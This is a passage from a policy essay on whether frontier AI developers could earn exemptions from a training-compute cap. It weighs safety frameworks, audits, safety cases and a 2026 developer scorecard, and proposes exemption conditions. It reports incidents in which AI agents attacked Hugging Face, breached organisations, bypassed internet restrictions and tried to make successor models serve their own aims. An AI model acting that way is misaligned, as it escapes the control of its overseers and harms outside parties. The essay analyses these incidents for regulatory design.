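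Companies might also race to qualify. If the statute limits the combined compute of all exempt runs, a developer that applies late may find no compute left. Companies will also work on whatever the panel measures. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical engineer whose new model is stuck in review because it is slightly worse at recognising certain faces. She has to spend her time fixing that instead of working on problems that could cause a catastrophe.

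Supporters would reply that they want developers to race to qualify, as long as the criteria measure something important. The panel could reduce the hurry by judging each year's applications together after a single closing date.

### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

Published safety frameworks are the easiest evidence to get. A framework sets out which abilities a company considers dangerous, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. This shows whether the company has thought about the problem and gives outsiders commitments to hold it to. But the company can rewrite its framework. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A panel that had granted a long exemption because of that pledge would have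 had to reconsider the exemption.

A framework may also be vague about who can stop a project. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. The index's reviewers could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Some companies may have more than one framework. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's SB 53 alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which Mowshowitz treats as evidence that companies will write one version for the law and another that they actually use.

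System cards, which developers publish with new models, describe the tests they ran and the results. They are more informative than frameworks because they concern an actual model. But the developer chooses the tests and how much to publish, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that leading companies are disclosing less. System cards also tend to describe a model at release, which is late for a rule about training. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) points out that the incidents of summer 2026 happened during research and testing, before the public had access to the models.

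Risk reports go further by estimating the danger from a company's models as a whole. Mowshowitz has found them enlightening and often embarrassing for the companies that wrote them. He doubts that anyone could specify a report that would be hard for an unwilling company to game. An assessor therefore shouldn't penalise a company just because its report contains more bad news than a competitor's.

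### Outside tests, embedded evaluators and audits

Independent tests can catch a developer that exaggerates, and Stanford HAI notes that their results don't always confirm what developers report. But a test covers only the abilities somebody thought to look for, and few evaluators are truly independent of developers. Most researchers able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and many academics depend on companies for computing power.

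Westover warns that making permission depend on test results discourages companies from giving models tasks on which they might behave badly, such as hacking exercises. People might then think the models are safer than they are. A panel could prevent this by choosing the tests and counting a missing result as a failure.

Embedded evaluators can see what a published document leaves out, such as whether staff follow the framework when a deadline is close. Anthropic has begun working with some, and OpenAI has promised to admit them. But companies have withheld some of the promised access, so an evaluator who sees nothing wrong may not have seen the project that has the problem. The evaluator's presence could also reassure people more than the access justifies.

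Security audits test a company's defences against theft, which matter for any model trained above the cap. Without an audit, the public can learn little about these defences. Companies rarely disclose how well they protect their models' weights, so the Future of Life Institute couldn't assess it. Westover cites an October 2026 press report that researchers from a security start-up had got inside Anthropic, which had led the institute's overall ranking a few months earlier.

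Passing an audit mainly shows that a company met a standard when it was audited. A large number of repairs is also ambiguous evidence. The 18,000 security issues Anthropic fixed show that it searched hard for problems, but also that it had many to fix.

### Safety cases

A safety case can draw on all this evidence, and its main advantage is that it can give developers credit for measures that no compute limit accounts for. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a company that catches its models trying to make the next model serve their own aims. Slowing down would help, but the company most needs to stop using the misaligned models until it has a remedy. A rule based on risk would encourage both this and closer monitoring.

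Lifland and colleagues also explain why a safety case can mislead. Developers will press the assessors to accept that their AI isn't risky, and it is hard to build an institution that withstands that pressure. Assessments of near-term risk may also give companies too little reason to do long-term safety research. Lifland and colleagues think the best version of this system would be better than a fixed compute limit, but that a poor version could crowd out rules that are harder to game.

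Westover thinks dangerous companies would carry on "with a stamp of approval", because there is no agreed science of risk assessment and the pressure to continue is strong. He still wants risk assessment to inform the pace of development, but he doesn't want companies to keep going at full speed until an assessment goes against them.

This criticism is less damaging to an exemption from a cap than to a system with no cap. If the panel rejects a bad safety case, the ordinary limit still applies, and even if it wrongly accepts one, the statute still limits the size of the run. Mistakes about safety cases therefore do less harm under a cap, as long as exemptions stay rare.

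### The developer scorecards

The Future of Life Institute published the fullest comparison of 2026 in July. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, mostly from public documents, and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the areas, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). These are the overall results and the grades for three of the areas:

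| Developer | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
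| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

If a legislature used these grades directly, who was exempt would depend almost entirely on the pass mark. A pass mark of B would exempt nobody. C+ would exempt only Anthropic, and C would add OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are among the companies the cap is mainly meant to limit. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, which is far too small a difference to decide who may train a much larger model. Even with all seven experts grading every area, three or four of them could have closed the gap by each raising one grade by one step.

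The index measures transparency and policy positions as well as practice. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer the survey. Mistral told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Some indicators do fit Mistral poorly, because it publishes models for anyone to download and modify, but an open model trained above the cap would be one of the hardest to withdraw.

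The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Its evidence also stops at 3 June 2026. OpenAI led the risk assessment category, partly because it ran a broad range of tests, but the evidence doesn't cover an incident the following month, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

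SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' published safety frameworks, also updated its ratings in July. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own section on frameworks, so agreement between the two would be weaker confirmation than agreement between independent raters. A panel could reasonably use scorecards to decide what to investigate, but it should do its own grading.

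### What the incidents say about reputation

The Hugging Face attack was the best known of several incidents in 2026. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to what was effectively a shared message board, and noticed this only after the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Common Dreams also mentions Meta models breaking the company's safeguards. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that the companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

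These events count against using reputation as a criterion, because the two companies at the top of the scorecard both failed to control models they were testing. But they don't show that the companies at the bottom are safer, because a developer that monitors its models closely finds more incidents, and an honest one reports more of them. Suppose a careful company has 10 incidents and reports 9, while a careless one has 50 and reports 5. Anyone who counts only the reports will think the careful company is nearly twice as bad.

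Mandatory reporting would make incident records more useful. According to Fist and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to say whether internal use of a model was involved. Developers would also send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. Even then, an assessor should look mainly at how quickly the developer noticed the problem and whether it happened again.

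A clean record would be weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. The illustrative limit allows four exempt runs in the first year, and even if each had a 50% chance of causing a serious incident, all four would go well one time in sixteen. An assessor would need about 300 runs without a serious incident to be 95% confident that the chance is below 1% per run.

Reputation also depends on people and circumstances that can change. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams, suggests a more demanding test of a company's intentions: writing the strong federal bill that Amodei's essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic publicly supports it.

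### Two readings of the pauses

OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September it announced a wider pause after an agent bypassed internet restrictions, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

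Besides delaying its next pre-training run, Anthropic paused new frontier releases until it gets better at spotting misuse. Amodei says no incident prompted the training delay, and that it will last longer if the company isn't satisfied by January. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Supporters of exemptions can read all this as evidence that safety processes work. The companies gave up time and revenue, and OpenAI withheld a model because of its own test results. Developers that do this without a legal order might well obey the conditions of a licence.

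Critics can reply that OpenAI's training pauses came after its models had already acted outside their limits. Each company also chose how long to pause and decides for itself when it is safe to continue. Hatheway made a similar complaint in May about Anthropic's decision to withhold its hacking model, Mythos. She accepted that people saw the decision as responsible, but objected that the public was relying on the discretion of a few executives.

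The critics' reading fits the pauses in training better than the shelved release. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it, which is how testing should work. But a training cap is meant to act before such a model exists, and OpenAI had already trained this one before the tests. The decision is good evidence about how OpenAI handles releases, but much weaker evidence that it should be allowed to train a larger model.

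The best evidence of restraint would be a company pausing before any harm occurred, under a rule it had already published, and letting an outsider decide when to restart. None of the 2026 pauses clearly meets all these conditions, and the companies' statements about future pauses don't either. According to the Future of Life Institute, the companies make any pause conditional on rivals in several countries stopping at the same time, and they haven't specified what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

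### Conditions that both sides might accept

No conditions would satisfy critics who oppose every exemption, but those who mainly fear regulatory capture or weak evidence might accept an exemption that leaves regulators little discretion. Supporters could accept strict conditions if they knew them in advance.

The panel should therefore publish its tests and passing scores before anyone applies. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* says officials seemed to make up the rules as they went when the US briefly restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, and mentions fears that they were pursuing a grudge. Companies can't plan around rules like that, and the public can't tell whether an approval reflects safety or political favour.

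The developer should not choose its assessor. Suppose five qualified assessors each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous run. If the regulator assigns one at random, a dangerous run has a 20% chance of approval. If the developer can keep trying assessors until one agrees, the chance is 67%. Applicants should pay assessors through a common fund, so that no assessor depends on keeping a particular client.

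People disagree about who the assessors should be. The original FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license independent organisations, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, also prefers private verification, because he thinks a single licensing body would have too much power over such a broad technology. But a small market for assessors could protect incumbents. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* warns that new companies could run out of money while waiting for an appointment. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to review the assessor market every year for capacity, barriers to entry and independence. An exemption system should include the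 same annual review.

The safety framework a company submits should bind it for the whole training run. The company could strengthen the framework at any time but would need the panel's consent to weaken it. The company's staff should work from the same document that it submits for the licence, so that there is no separate version for regulators.

Every exemption should expire, as the run licence described earlier does, and some events should suspend it automatically. These could include a developer refusing access to an evaluator, exceeding its licensed compute or missing a reporting deadline, or a model acting without permission on somebody else's systems. Automatic suspension protects the agency from lobbying when lobbying would be strongest. Only concealment should lead to automatic revocation. If a reported incident ended the licence for good, engineers would have a strong reason not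 to report it.

The FRONTIER Act contains a weaker power of this kind. According to WLRN, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", although other accounts mention only deployment. The threshold for stopping training under a licence should be much lower than an imminent catastrophe, because the licence lets the company do something that the law forbids everyone else to do.

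Finally, until researchers can show convincingly that a dangerous model is under control, the panel should accept only the argument that a planned model is too weak to be dangerous. This answers Westover's main objection, but the exemption would become less useful as algorithms improve. A developer that wanted a much more capable model would have to wait for better safety research, however good its record was.

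Few companies, if any, would meet these conditions in December 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic would both have faced suspension over the summer's incidents, and neither has yet given evaluators all the access it promised. A legislature could still write the exemption into the statute, where it would go unused until a company qualified. This would give supporters a definite standard to work towards and critics a cap that for now had no exceptions.
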